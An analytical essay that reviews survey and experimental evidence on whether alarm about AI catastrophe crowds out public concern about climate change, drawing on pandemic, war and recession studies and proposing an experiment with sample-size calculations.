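In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, looked for signs, including in search data, that concern about extinction was distracting people from other concerns about AI. He came to think he was asking the wrong question. He argued that people who object to talk of extinction mostly think the risk is unreal or unknowable, while people who talk about it think it is large enough to come first. If the two groups agreed about the risk, they would have little left to argue about, because a negligible danger deserves no attention and a serious one deserves plenty.

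Some arithmetic with the figures in The Spectator Australia shows how much depends on the estimate. The magazine cites a median estimate of 1 in 20 from a survey of AI researchers, which it treats as the chance of losing everyone, and a World Health Organization estimate of 250,000 extra deaths a year from climate change. With 8 billion people alive, expected deaths from AI are the probability times 8 billion:

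- at 1 in 20, 400 million deaths, or 1,600 years of those climate deaths
- at 1 in a million, 8,000 deaths, or about 12 days of them

Someone who starts from the first figure will think almost any shift towards AI is overdue, while someone who starts from the second will think it a scandal. Neither needs a view about how worry works to reach that conclusion. The calculation also leaves out any chance that climate change itself is existential, as Hattiangadi and colleagues believe, and it doesn't estimate how many deaths an extra newspaper article or grant would prevent.

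Grunewald's argument explains much of the anger in this dispute, but it settles only whether a loss of climate concern would be bad, not whether one has occurred. Prideaux and McKibben both put the climate first and accept that AI is dangerous, yet Prideaux fears that alarm about AI is a distraction and McKibben hopes it will help. Agreement about the risks wouldn't end their disagreement. People who think both dangers are large have the most reason to find out whether one concern displaces the other, because they stand to lose something either way.

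The factual dispute comes down to four questions:

- Is worry limited within a person? Mowshowitz and Hopkins expect people to have room for both dangers. Anyone who believes in a finite pool of worry expects the opposite.
- Is news space fixed? The Spectator Australia and the people who fear distraction both write as though it were, and disagree about who should get it.
- Does donors' money move? Chatonsky's argument from neglect might persuade a climate funder to switch, or it might bring in people who had never given to either cause.
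- Does work on AI use up political effort, or can the two causes share it, as they might in a campaign against a data centre?

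## What pandemic, war and recession did to concern about climate

If people have a finite pool of worry, a large and sudden new threat should make them worry less about climate change. Researchers have tested this using COVID-19, the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and the recession that began in 2008. In most cases, people talked much less about the climate but stayed about as worried about it. A few studies found a drop in worry, and the reasons for it matter when applying these findings to AI.

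### Worry during the pandemic

Evensen and colleagues questioned 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Both times, people answered four questions about how serious climate change was and five about whether it was real and human-made. Three of the four seriousness ratings showed no significant change. The fourth, for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, or 0.09 of a standard deviation. Belief that climate change was real rose very slightly on four of the five questions.

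With a panel that large, Evensen and colleagues would usually detect a shift of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so they are unlikely to have missed a big drop. To check whether the climate protests and wildfires between the surveys had kept concern up, they asked people which of these events they had heard about. The answers did not correlate significantly with changes in how serious people thought climate change was. A bigger weakness is that the surveys measured judgements, not feelings. Someone can still believe that climate change is very serious while worrying about it less, and the researchers suggested that later studies use more emotional measures.

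Sisco and colleagues asked people in the United States, Italy and China directly about worry, and separately about attention. An early poster from the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), describes about 20,000 survey responses, 15,000 of them from repeated surveys between December 2019 and August 2020. The team also collected 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. Because the repeated surveys began in December 2019, they include ratings from before most people had heard of the virus.

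As worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. People who became more worried about COVID-19 also tended to become more worried about the climate. Terrorism has even less to do with a virus, yet people also worried about it more and paid it less attention as COVID-19 cases rose. The poster concluded that "worry begets worry". The 2023 article that followed more cautiously reported only limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. That caution seems right, because the pandemic affected everyone and left no comparison group. Someone who lost a job or slept badly in April 2020 may have rated every danger higher that month.

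Results from other countries are mixed. *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) used data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. Germans became more concerned about their health and the economy during the pandemic, but their concern about the climate did not fall, and for a time it seems to have been stronger. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025), a review of this research, lists a small fall in climate concern in Norway and a rise in several other European countries. If the pool of worry were small enough to matter in practice, the pandemic should have lowered climate concern nearly everywhere.

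### Attention during the pandemic

The evidence on attention is much more consistent. Evensen and colleagues also analysed almost 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom. Between March 2019 and February 2020, 0.145 per cent of them contained the word "climate". From March to August 2020 the share fell by 56 per cent, to 0.064 per cent. It was lower in every one of those pandemic months than in any month of the year before.

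The fall was much larger than it would have been if tweets about COVID-19 had displaced every other subject equally. Tweets containing "covid" made up 1.5 per cent of the total, so climate would have lost only about 1.5 per cent of its share. Many tweets about the pandemic didn't use the word, but even ten times as many would account for only about a quarter of the fall. Climate lost far more than most subjects did, perhaps because people who tweet about one public crisis are the most likely to switch to another.

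On Facebook the drop was larger still. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) examined every link Americans shared on the site between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of links about climate change fell by 80 per cent as the virus spread in spring 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, and then fell again. So events could still draw people's attention to climate change during the pandemic.

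Some of this attention was lost mainly because the pandemic disrupted climate events, rather than because it competed with climate for attention. Lockdowns stopped the school strikes that had kept climate in the news in 2019, and the United Nations postponed its Glasgow climate conference by a year, so people had less to share. Attention was also unusually high before the pandemic, because the strikes of September 2019 were among the largest climate protests ever. The falls of 56 and 80 per cent therefore probably overstate how much attention a new threat takes from climate when marches and conferences go on as usual.

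COVID-19 didn't push every subject aside. Sisco and colleagues found that when attention to the virus rose on Twitter and in the news, so did attention to unemployment and the economy. Those subjects were part of the story of the pandemic, while climate change mostly wasn't.

### Does less fear on Twitter mean less worry?

Two studies of Twitter suggest that worry about climate change fell along with attention to it. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, compared daily COVID-19 cases and deaths with tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021. On days with more cases and deaths, people posted fewer climate tweets, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. Climate tweets declined even though more people were using Twitter, the United States had more wildfires and the Atlantic had more hurricanes.

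Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022), an announcement from the researchers' university, reports a sample of nearly 19 million tweets. The title overstates what the study found, because the researchers measured what people posted, not how concerned the public was.

The difference matters because the people who tweet about the climate can change from day to day. Suppose 100 people are tweeting about the climate and 40 of them sound frightened. Cases surge, and 30 of the frightened ones start tweeting about the virus instead. Only 10 of the remaining 70 climate tweeters sound frightened, so the share has fallen from 40 to 14 per cent, although nobody's feelings about the climate have changed. A survey would still have reached the 30 who switched.

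*Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) extended the analysis to nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. It measured emotion using three lists of words that researchers have scored for emotion, and controlled for hurricanes, wildfires, the 2020 presidential election and media coverage of climate. Expressions of fear and anxiety about the climate still fell when COVID-19 surged. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

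These controls make it less likely that some other event caused the pattern, but frightened people could still have switched subjects without worrying less about climate change. The surveys are therefore better evidence about worry. But tweets are unprompted, whereas a survey question about climate change reminds people of it and may revive a worry they hadn't felt for weeks. If worry moves people to vote or protest only when they feel it without a reminder, the Twitter studies may have picked up a loss that the surveys missed.

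### People who worry about everything

Several other studies surveyed people only once and checked whether those who worried more about a new crisis also worried more about the climate. They usually did, but anxious people may rate every threat high, which can hide crowding out.

Suppose Ann rates her worry about both COVID-19 and the climate at 7 out of 10, and Bob rates both of his at 3. Then cases surge. Ann's worry about COVID-19 rises to 9 and her worry about the climate falls to 6, while Bob's ratings move to 5 and 2. Both now worry more about COVID-19 and less about the climate, as we would expect if one worry crowds out the other. But a pollster who questions them only after the surge will find Ann more worried than Bob about both dangers, and may conclude that worrying about one makes people worry more about the other.

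*Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes a survey by Vercammen and colleagues of 539 young British adults. Those who often worried about the climate also worried more often about politics, the economy, COVID-19 and their relationships. Only about 14 per cent worried about the climate more often than they typically worried about other things.

In an online survey of 434 American adults in February 2021, people who thought COVID-19 was a severe disease tended to be more concerned about the climate, while people who thought they were likely to catch it tended to be less concerned. This may mean that only a personal threat displaces concern about the climate. But Democrats were more likely than Republicans to consider the virus serious, and they were already more worried about the climate, so politics could explain at least the first link. It is hard to tell from a single survey.

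The same problem affects the most striking result from a war zone. Błaszczyk and Dyczek used a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from September and October 2023, about nineteen months into Russia's full-scale invasion. People rated the war's effect on their lives from 0 to 10 and said how worried they were about personally experiencing bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years. Just over half said the war had changed their lives completely. Their odds of high rather than low climate worry were 2.35 times those of people who gave ratings of 5 or below, after adjusting for age, sex, region and whether they lived in a town.

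That ratio makes the difference sound larger than it is. In the raw figures, 56 per cent of the people who chose 10 were highly worried, compared with 40 per cent of those who chose 6 to 9 and 44 per cent of those who chose 5 or below. Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that only the most severe experiences of war make people more alert to other dangers. However, some people tend to choose the end of any scale, which would produce much the same pattern without any such threshold.

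The question about weather may also have measured something other than concern about the climate. For someone whose power station has been bombed, a cold winter is more dangerous than it used to be, whatever they think about global warming. And since nobody had asked these people before the invasion, Błaszczyk and Dyczek couldn't tell whether the war had raised their worry or they had always been more worried. The survey does show that many people can fear the weather in the middle of a war.

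A panel would compare Ann's and Bob's answers with their own earlier ones, but it can't correct for a bad year in which everyone becomes more anxious. *Current global crises and youth mental health in Germany* reports that young Germans' worries about several crises rose together between 2022 and 2024. Over the following year, worry about war stayed at 70 per cent, while worries about the climate, the economy, terrorism, migration and the pandemic all eased slightly. The joint rise is evidence against a tightly fixed total amount of worry. It also suggests that a general mood can raise all worries at once, which could hide some crowding out.

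### Before and after the outbreak of war

In *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, Stefkovics (2025) compared two rounds of a survey of about 27,000 people across the European Union. The first took place in January 2022, just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the second that autumn. Fear of climate change rose in 19 of the 27 member states, stayed the same in eight and fell in none.

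The summer between those rounds was the hottest Europe had recorded up to then, so heat may have raised climate fear while the war lowered it. Stefkovics also found that fear rose slightly less in countries closer to the fighting. Measured against the more distant countries, this looks like a small amount of crowding out, even though climate fear rose overall. Stefkovics thinks this is probably because people nearer the war faced more danger from it. But the heat and drought of 2022 were also especially severe in western and southern Europe, far from the front, which could have produced the same difference.

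The clearest fall in worry comes from Israel. In *Does Climate Change Worry Decrease during Armed Conflicts?*, Hamama-Raz and Shinan-Altman (2024) surveyed 402 Israelis in June 2022 and 202 of them again in March 2024, almost six months after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Their worry about climate change and their sense of the risk had both fallen significantly, but their environmental habits, such as walking short distances instead of driving, had not changed.

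This is better evidence for a finite pool than that from the Argentine farmers, since the study followed many more people through a real crisis. But the sample was still small, there was no comparison group, half of the original participants didn't return, and worry could have changed for other reasons over 21 months. Participants rated how often they had worries about the climate, from "never" to "often", so the scale partly measured attention. That may be one reason the result differs from the British one, though it doesn't explain why the Israelis also became less likely to agree with statements about the harm and threat of climate change.

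Direct experience of the war didn't seem to explain the fall in worry. About a third of the participants had lost someone, knew someone killed or injured, were close to a hostage, or had been evacuated from their homes. In 2024 they were not significantly less worried about the climate than the others, but the group had only 66 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. If the result holds in larger samples, the fall would have come from something all Israelis shared, such as the news, rather than from personal danger. That would make the Israeli result more relevant to AI, which most people also know about from the news.

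### Experiments that brought one crisis to mind

Very few researchers in this area could randomly assign people to think about one crisis or another. Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues did so in *Credible Threat* (2020), with 3,203 American adults in April 2020. Each person answered ten short online questions about either the coronavirus or climate change. For 800 of them, the last question listed six kinds of research the government could fund, and they could tick as many as they liked. Three concerned pandemics (vaccines, tests and treatments), and three concerned the climate (renewable energy, carbon removal and reflecting sunlight away from the Earth).

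| Average number of policies ticked | Coronavirus survey | Climate survey |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic research (out of 3) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| Climate research (out of 3) | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Total (out of 6) | 2.33 | 2.45 |

People who had just answered questions about the virus supported fewer climate policies. Judging by the confidence intervals, the gap of 0.39 is about 0.4 of a standard deviation, far larger than any change in the British panel. Total support hardly changed, which could mean that people have a fixed amount of support to give, or that many people tick two or three boxes on any list and then move on.

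No group answered questions about a neutral subject, so the experiment can't show whether the questions about the virus lowered support for climate research or the questions about the climate raised it. Bostrom and colleagues also found that people who supported more pandemic policies tended to support more climate policies (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for political views). They thought this supported the idea that concern about one threat goes with concern about the other, but we would also expect it if some people like government research in general.

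Experiments on the war have had mixed results. Błaszczyk and Dyczek report that Genschel and colleagues found that mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression to Europeans lowered their support for climate policies, compared with a message about the climate alone. Rinscheid and Koos found no such drop when they asked Germans about climate measures in light of the war. All of these experiments measured support for policies within minutes of a prompt. They give good reason to distrust a climate poll taken in a week when another crisis fills the news, but they don't show that people worried less about climate change or that any effect would last.

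### Recession

The idea that new worries displace concern about climate change gained much of its support after the 2008 financial crisis, when concern about the climate fell in the United States. Scruggs and Benegal (2012), in *Declining public concern about climate change*, concluded from more than thirty years of opinion data that economic insecurity was the most likely cause. They found that concern fell further in European countries where unemployment rose more. Countries with milder recessions serve as a rough comparison group, but their politics also differed, and governments in trouble may have stopped talking about the climate.

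The rival explanation in the United States is that voters followed their politicians, as many Republicans turned against climate legislation in the same years that unemployment rose. Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's programme on climate communication, told E&E News (*Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?*) that he expected climate attitudes to stay steady in a later downturn even as voters' attention moved to the economy. Researchers followed 1,043 Americans, compared their climate opinions with their economic circumstances, and found little evidence that a worse economy changed their minds.

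*Do opinions regarding climate change adjust to economic conditions?* (2021), which used a large American panel, offers a way to reconcile these results. It found that climate concern varied with the state of the economy among people in the labour force, but not meaningfully among others, such as retirees.

Retired people hear the same bad economic news as everyone else, and many have savings to worry about. If worry were finite, we would expect that news to reduce their concern about climate at least a little. The pattern fits rational prioritisation better, since people who might lose their jobs have good reason to be less keen on policies that could eliminate jobs. It doesn't rule out a finite pool of worry, because people with jobs at risk presumably worried more about the economy too.

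Fear of extinction gives nobody a financial reason to want weaker climate policy, so this part of the evidence may have little bearing on AI catastrophe. Fear of losing one's job to AI could have an effect much more like a recession's.

### How far this applies to AI

COVID-19 closed schools and killed people's relatives, and war destroyed homes, whereas people read about an AI catastrophe in forecasts. In that way it is more like climate change, which people tend to see as distant and abstract. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* suggests that this perception is one reason loneliness and money troubles predict young people's mental health better than climate anxiety does.

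This difference suggests that AI should displace less worry than the pandemic did. If three months of lockdown changed Britons' view of climate change by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, a few weeks of headlines about rogue AI should change it by even less. The survey of 434 Americans fits this, since people who felt more likely to catch the virus tended to be less concerned about climate change, and few people expect AI to kill them soon.

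However, a threat might displace climate change because it is similar, not because it is close. In June 2020, Evensen and colleagues asked people in the United Kingdom whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future:

| Bigger threat to the future of | COVID-19 | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| The United Kingdom | 43% | 42% |
| Europe | 40% | 45% |
| The world | 33% | 55% |

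Even in lockdown, most people thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world than COVID-19, which competed for their concern mainly as a threat closer to home. AI catastrophe threatens the whole world's future, so it competes with climate change more directly. Someone who can worry about only one everyday threat and one threat to civilisation at a time might have worried about both COVID-19 and climate change, but might not be able to worry about both AI and climate change.

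None of these studies tested that possibility, and there is some evidence against it. Sisco and colleagues found that people saw COVID-19 and climate change as somewhat similar, and that this partly explained why worry about them rose together. People who see AI companies and oil companies as the same kind of problem might likewise become more worried about both.

How long the alarm lasts could matter too. The pandemic's effect on climate tweets weakened after 2020, as people got used to the virus and vaccines arrived. Alarm about AI has so far come in bursts, and if that continues, each burst may draw attention away from climate change for only a few weeks. But many people expect AI to keep getting more powerful, so they may not get used to it as they did to the virus.

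The finding most likely to apply to AI is Evensen and colleagues' suggestion that, in the decade after the recession, climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, at least in the United Kingdom. If that is right, climate worry should withstand most kinds of new threat. Alarm about AI should also take less attention from climate change than the pandemic did, because it doesn't stop climate marches or conferences. The evidence is least reassuring about climate change's rank among threats to the world, because neither the pandemic nor the wars seriously competed with it for that rank.

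## Experiments that show people warnings of AI catastrophe

Warnings about AI are easier to study than a pandemic or a war, because researchers can choose who sees them. Several teams have run experiments to learn how these warnings change people's views of AI, but none appears to have published a result for concern about climate change.

### Extinction and AI's present harms

The largest of these experiments tested the distraction hypothesis, which holds that talk of extinction draws concern away from AI's present harms. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar argument in Scientific American in 2023. Experiments on members of the public can test whether individuals are distracted in this way, but not whether the institutions that set budgets and write regulations are.

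*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses for all three experiments.

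Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone or politics between newspapers wouldn't affect the answers.

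Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment included all three questions.

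The existential headlines frightened people somewhat, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table gives the differences between people who read the existential headlines and the control group, with approximate 95 per cent intervals calculated from the p-values Hoes and Gilardi report.

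| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.05 to +0.31 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | +0.02 to +0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to +0.39 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.03 to +0.69 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to +0.32 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 |
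| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to +0.40 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, which is the study's best evidence for distraction. People may have felt that a biased hiring system mattered less compared with extinction, much as politics may have seemed less pressing to the Argentine farmers compared with a drought. The third experiment didn't reproduce the fall, and the gap between the two results is larger than chance would usually produce. It might matter that the second experiment included Britons, or that each participant in it rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them.

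The fall in perceived impact could still be due to chance, because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5 per cent level, three or four of those would look significant even if the headlines had no effect. After they adjusted their p-values to account for this, the fall narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

That adjustment protects against reporting effects that don't exist. But it also makes effects harder to find, and so makes it easier to conclude that there is no effect, which is the claim in the article's title. Before the adjustment, the fall was clearly significant. The third experiment supports the title better, because its interval makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claimed more carefully that discussion of long-term risks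 was "not automatically" coming at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Narayanan was responding to these experiments, which don't settle whether institutions get distracted. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats them as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation. It contrasts the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential AI governance agendas can hide documented harms, including environmental ones.

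### From AI's other harms to the climate

The existential headlines may have raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms because a system powerful enough to end humanity could also do smaller damage. But like Mowshowitz's argument about fear, this explanation applies only to dangers from AI, so the headlines may not increase concern about climate change.

One could also argue that two harms from AI compete more directly than AI and climate change do, because they appear in the same articles and come before the same regulators. If so, the lack of consistent displacement between them would suggest that worry about AI is unlikely to displace worry about climate change. It is hard to know which argument is stronger without an experiment that measures climate concern. The results do count against a pool of worry so limited that any new fear about AI noticeably lowers concern about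 its other harms. But a new fear could still reduce dozens of other worries, from money to crime, each by too little to notice.

Participants also read only five headlines, and only once. They did so in the first half of 2024, long before the alarm of September 2026. Because the control group read nothing, the comparison can't separate the effect of reading about extinction from that of reading any news about AI.

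Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants how important other societal issues were, but their article doesn't report the answers. Their data are public in the Harvard Dataverse, so if climate change was one of the issues, other researchers could check whether the existential headlines made participants rate it as less important. An experiment with 3,000 people split evenly into four groups would usually detect a shift of about 0.15 of a standard deviation, but it might well miss a smaller one.

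No other published experiment appears to have shown people warnings of AI catastrophe and then reported their concern about the climate, their support for climate policy or their giving to climate causes. Even without such a test, the idea of a "pool of worry" has reached academic writing on AI. *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) lists the phrase among its keywords.

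The closest experiment warned people about AI's electricity use, not about catastrophe. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) studied 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings, some read that it could consume as much electricity as a country such as Ireland, and a control group read neither. On a scale from −100 to 100, the warning about electricity use lowered people's belief that AI would be good for the environment by 29 points and their expectations of what AI would do for humanity in general by 11 points. It raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5 points.

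So a warning about electricity made people gloomier about AI as a whole, another case of concern spreading from one aspect of a technology to the rest of it. Brodeur and colleagues didn't measure how worried people were about climate change, and the answers would have been hard to interpret anyway, because every text they showed people opened by mentioning "the challenges of climate change".

Other studies suggest how much a warning can change people's fear of AI. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, by Johanna, describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Participants read a fearful, hopeful or mixed article about AI risk, or were in a control group. The fearful article increased, from 2 to 9 per cent, the share who gave existential risk the highest possible rating. All the outcomes were about AI, so the experiment didn't test whether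 the articles changed concern about climate change. Johanna cautions that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

Longer exposure can change people's views more, at least if they are new to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares, who leads a research institute that warns about AI, argued for about an hour that superintelligence could kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. It rose by 12 points among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject. The survey had no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The audience had also chosen to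 come, and was already far more worried than most AI researchers.

*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses why people rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Of these people, 36 per cent said other priorities mattered more, and they mentioned climate change especially often. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43 versus 28 per cent). A warning about AI may remind people who already put climate change first of that danger, and could even strengthen their concern about it. If the same warning lowers other people's climate concern, the average might not change, so an experiment should also record what people thought about both dangers beforehand.

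### The warning that mobilises people least

Campaigners who want the public to demand AI regulation have tested which warnings work best. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published that November. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random from the 18. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

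Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did better among people aged 18 to 24, but still came only fourth.

If warnings of extinction turn few people into activists, they can't draw many away from climate campaigns. They might still displace worry about the climate, because people can be frightened and do nothing. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that reminders of death make people defensive, so they notice a message about extinction and then dismiss it. Someone who dismisses the warning has no reason to worry less about the climate, though reading it still takes a moment of their attention.

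The test also ranked the six themes against each other, so one had to come last even if all were highly persuasive. Its rank therefore doesn't show how many people it would mobilise. None of the themes was climate change, and a message that does badly against one about children could still do well against one about emissions. The survey took place eleven months before the alarm of September 2026, which may have made extinction seem much less abstract.

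Warnings about jobs may be more likely than warnings of catastrophe to displace climate concern, since they mobilise more people and resemble the threat of unemployment that seems to have lowered climate concern after 2008. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested political statements about AI and automation on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A pessimistic statement about work raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. The study didn't examine whether this came at the expense of other issues.

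Battiston and colleagues also found that almost 43 per cent of participants said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3 per cent of the sample signed the real petition when the survey ended with a link to it. Studies that measure climate effort by asking people what they intend to do could similarly overestimate how much they will do.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

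A similar fear about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, is that people who hear it might cool the planet will make less effort to cut emissions. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) tested this on 2,284 Americans. One group read about reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, another read about ordinary ways to cut emissions, and a third read about racism. Everyone also read texts about abortion and gene editing, so that they wouldn't guess which subject the researchers cared about.

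Participants earned a small sum by answering questions about the texts and could donate from it to climate charities. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also recorded clicks on climate petitions, support for a carbon tax and intentions to reduce emissions. They found no significant effect of reading about geoengineering, and further tests gave evidence against a large one.

An experiment on AI could adopt most of this design, with people assigned at random to four groups:

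- An AI group reads warnings of AI catastrophe, preferably real articles from September 2026.
- A climate group reads equally alarming articles about climate change. Its answers show how far the climate measures can move, and whether warnings about the climate lower concern about AI.
- A third group reads about another danger, such as an engineered pandemic. If its climate concern falls as far as the AI group's, the cause is probably fear in general.
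- A neutral group reads articles of the same length about something harmless.

Participants would rate their worry about climate change, AI and several other issues on separate scales, before reading the first article and again afterwards. They should rank the issues only at the end, because putting AI first might affect how they then rate their worry about climate change.

If an experiment lets each person keep $5 or divide it between a climate charity, an AI safety charity and a food bank, climate donations might fall simply because the AI charity is an added option. Researchers could solve this by leaving the AI charity off half the lists, chosen at random. If people who read the AI warning still gave less to the climate charity than people who hadn't, even with no AI charity on the list, the warning itself would have made them less willing to give to it.

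It is useful to measure donations of real money because people's feelings often don't match what they give. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave some of 1,654 American parents an AI-written letter about climate change in the voice of a person from the future, sometimes their own child. The letters increased empathy but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to charity.

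Reading a single article is not much like weeks of alarm. Participants could instead read two articles a week for four weeks and answer the questions after the first article, after the last, and a month later. If climate worry fell after the first article but recovered by the end, the article had probably just distracted people temporarily. If it was still lower a month after the last article, the finite pool of worry hypothesis would have much better support than it has now. Participants would see other news in the meantime, but so would the neutral group.

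Researchers could also run part of the test outside a survey. Merk and Wagner used Facebook to show about 340,000 people messages about geoengineering or about climate change in general, and measured support for a large American environmental group. The geoengineering messages mostly did not change support, except when they used extreme messengers and framings. Few framings are more extreme than human extinction, so toning down the warnings might remove whatever causes the effect.

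### How many people it would take

The number of people needed depends mainly on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Call the effect d, measured in standard deviations, and the number of people in each group n. The difference between two groups' averages has a standard error of √(2/n). To count as significant at the 5 per cent level, the difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. For the experiment to pass that mark 80 per cent of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, which makes 2.80 in total:

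d = 2.80 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

To detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, an experiment needs about 1,570 people in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,280 per group, or roughly 25,000 across all four groups.

The size to plan for depends on how frightening the warnings are, because climate worry can lose only part of what AI worry gains unless displacement is worse than one for one. Hoes and Gilardi raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about 0.25 points on a five-point scale. If the standard deviation on that scale is about one point, which is typical, and worry about AI rises by a similar amount, the sums work out as follows:

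| Share of the new AI worry that comes from climate worry | Fall in climate worry | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.25 standard deviations | 250 |
| 40 per cent | 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 20 per cent | 0.05 | 6,280 |

A fairly cheap study could therefore find out whether worry about climate change falls by as much as worry about AI rises. A smaller fall would be much harder to detect. But if showing people the warnings repeatedly doubled the rise in AI worry, the fall in climate worry would also double, and the experiment would need only a quarter as many people.

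Asking everyone about climate change beforehand also reduces the number of participants needed. If people's ratings before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier rating cuts the required number by about half, to around 800 people per group for an effect of 0.1 and 3,200 for 0.05. Repeated exposure offsets some of this reduction because people drop out. If a third left before the follow-up, the researchers would have to recruit 50% more people.

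An experiment that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one. Researchers can address this with an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they choose the smallest effect they would care about, say 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. They conclude that the warnings have no meaningful effect only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −0.1 and +0.1.

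Two studies could both find that climate worry fell by 0.02 standard deviations but differ in how large a fall they can rule out. With 200 people in each group, the interval would run from about −0.18 to +0.14. That result wouldn't be significant, but it would be compatible with a fall twice as large as the one Britons showed on their most affected rating during lockdown. With 1,570 people in each group, the interval would run from −0.08 to +0.04, which would rule out a fall of 0.1.

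A limit of 0.1 may still be too high. Climate worry among Britons fell by 0.09 when the pandemic arrived, so researchers could conclude that AI warnings were harmless even if they lowered worry by as much. A limit of 0.05 would be more convincing, but without using earlier ratings to reduce the sample, researchers would need about 6,850 people in each group. If the warnings had no effect, that would give an 80 per cent chance of showing that any effect was smaller than 0.05.

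## What polls show about climate concern as fear of AI has grown

Intelligent Insurer's headline about AI overtaking climate change was based on AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026). Ipsos surveyed 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions and 24,000 members of the public in 19 for the report. Both groups ranked 20 risks by potential impact on society. Among the experts, AI and big data rose from fourth in 2025 to first, and climate change dropped to second. Among the public, AI rose from seventh to second, while climate change stayed first in every age group.

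AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025) uses the term "experts" loosely. In fact, 82 per cent of the panel worked at AXA, mostly in risk management, and the company included its staff whatever their speciality. Most of the others worked in financial services. Their answers are a guide to opinion in the insurance industry, which has its own reasons to watch AI closely.

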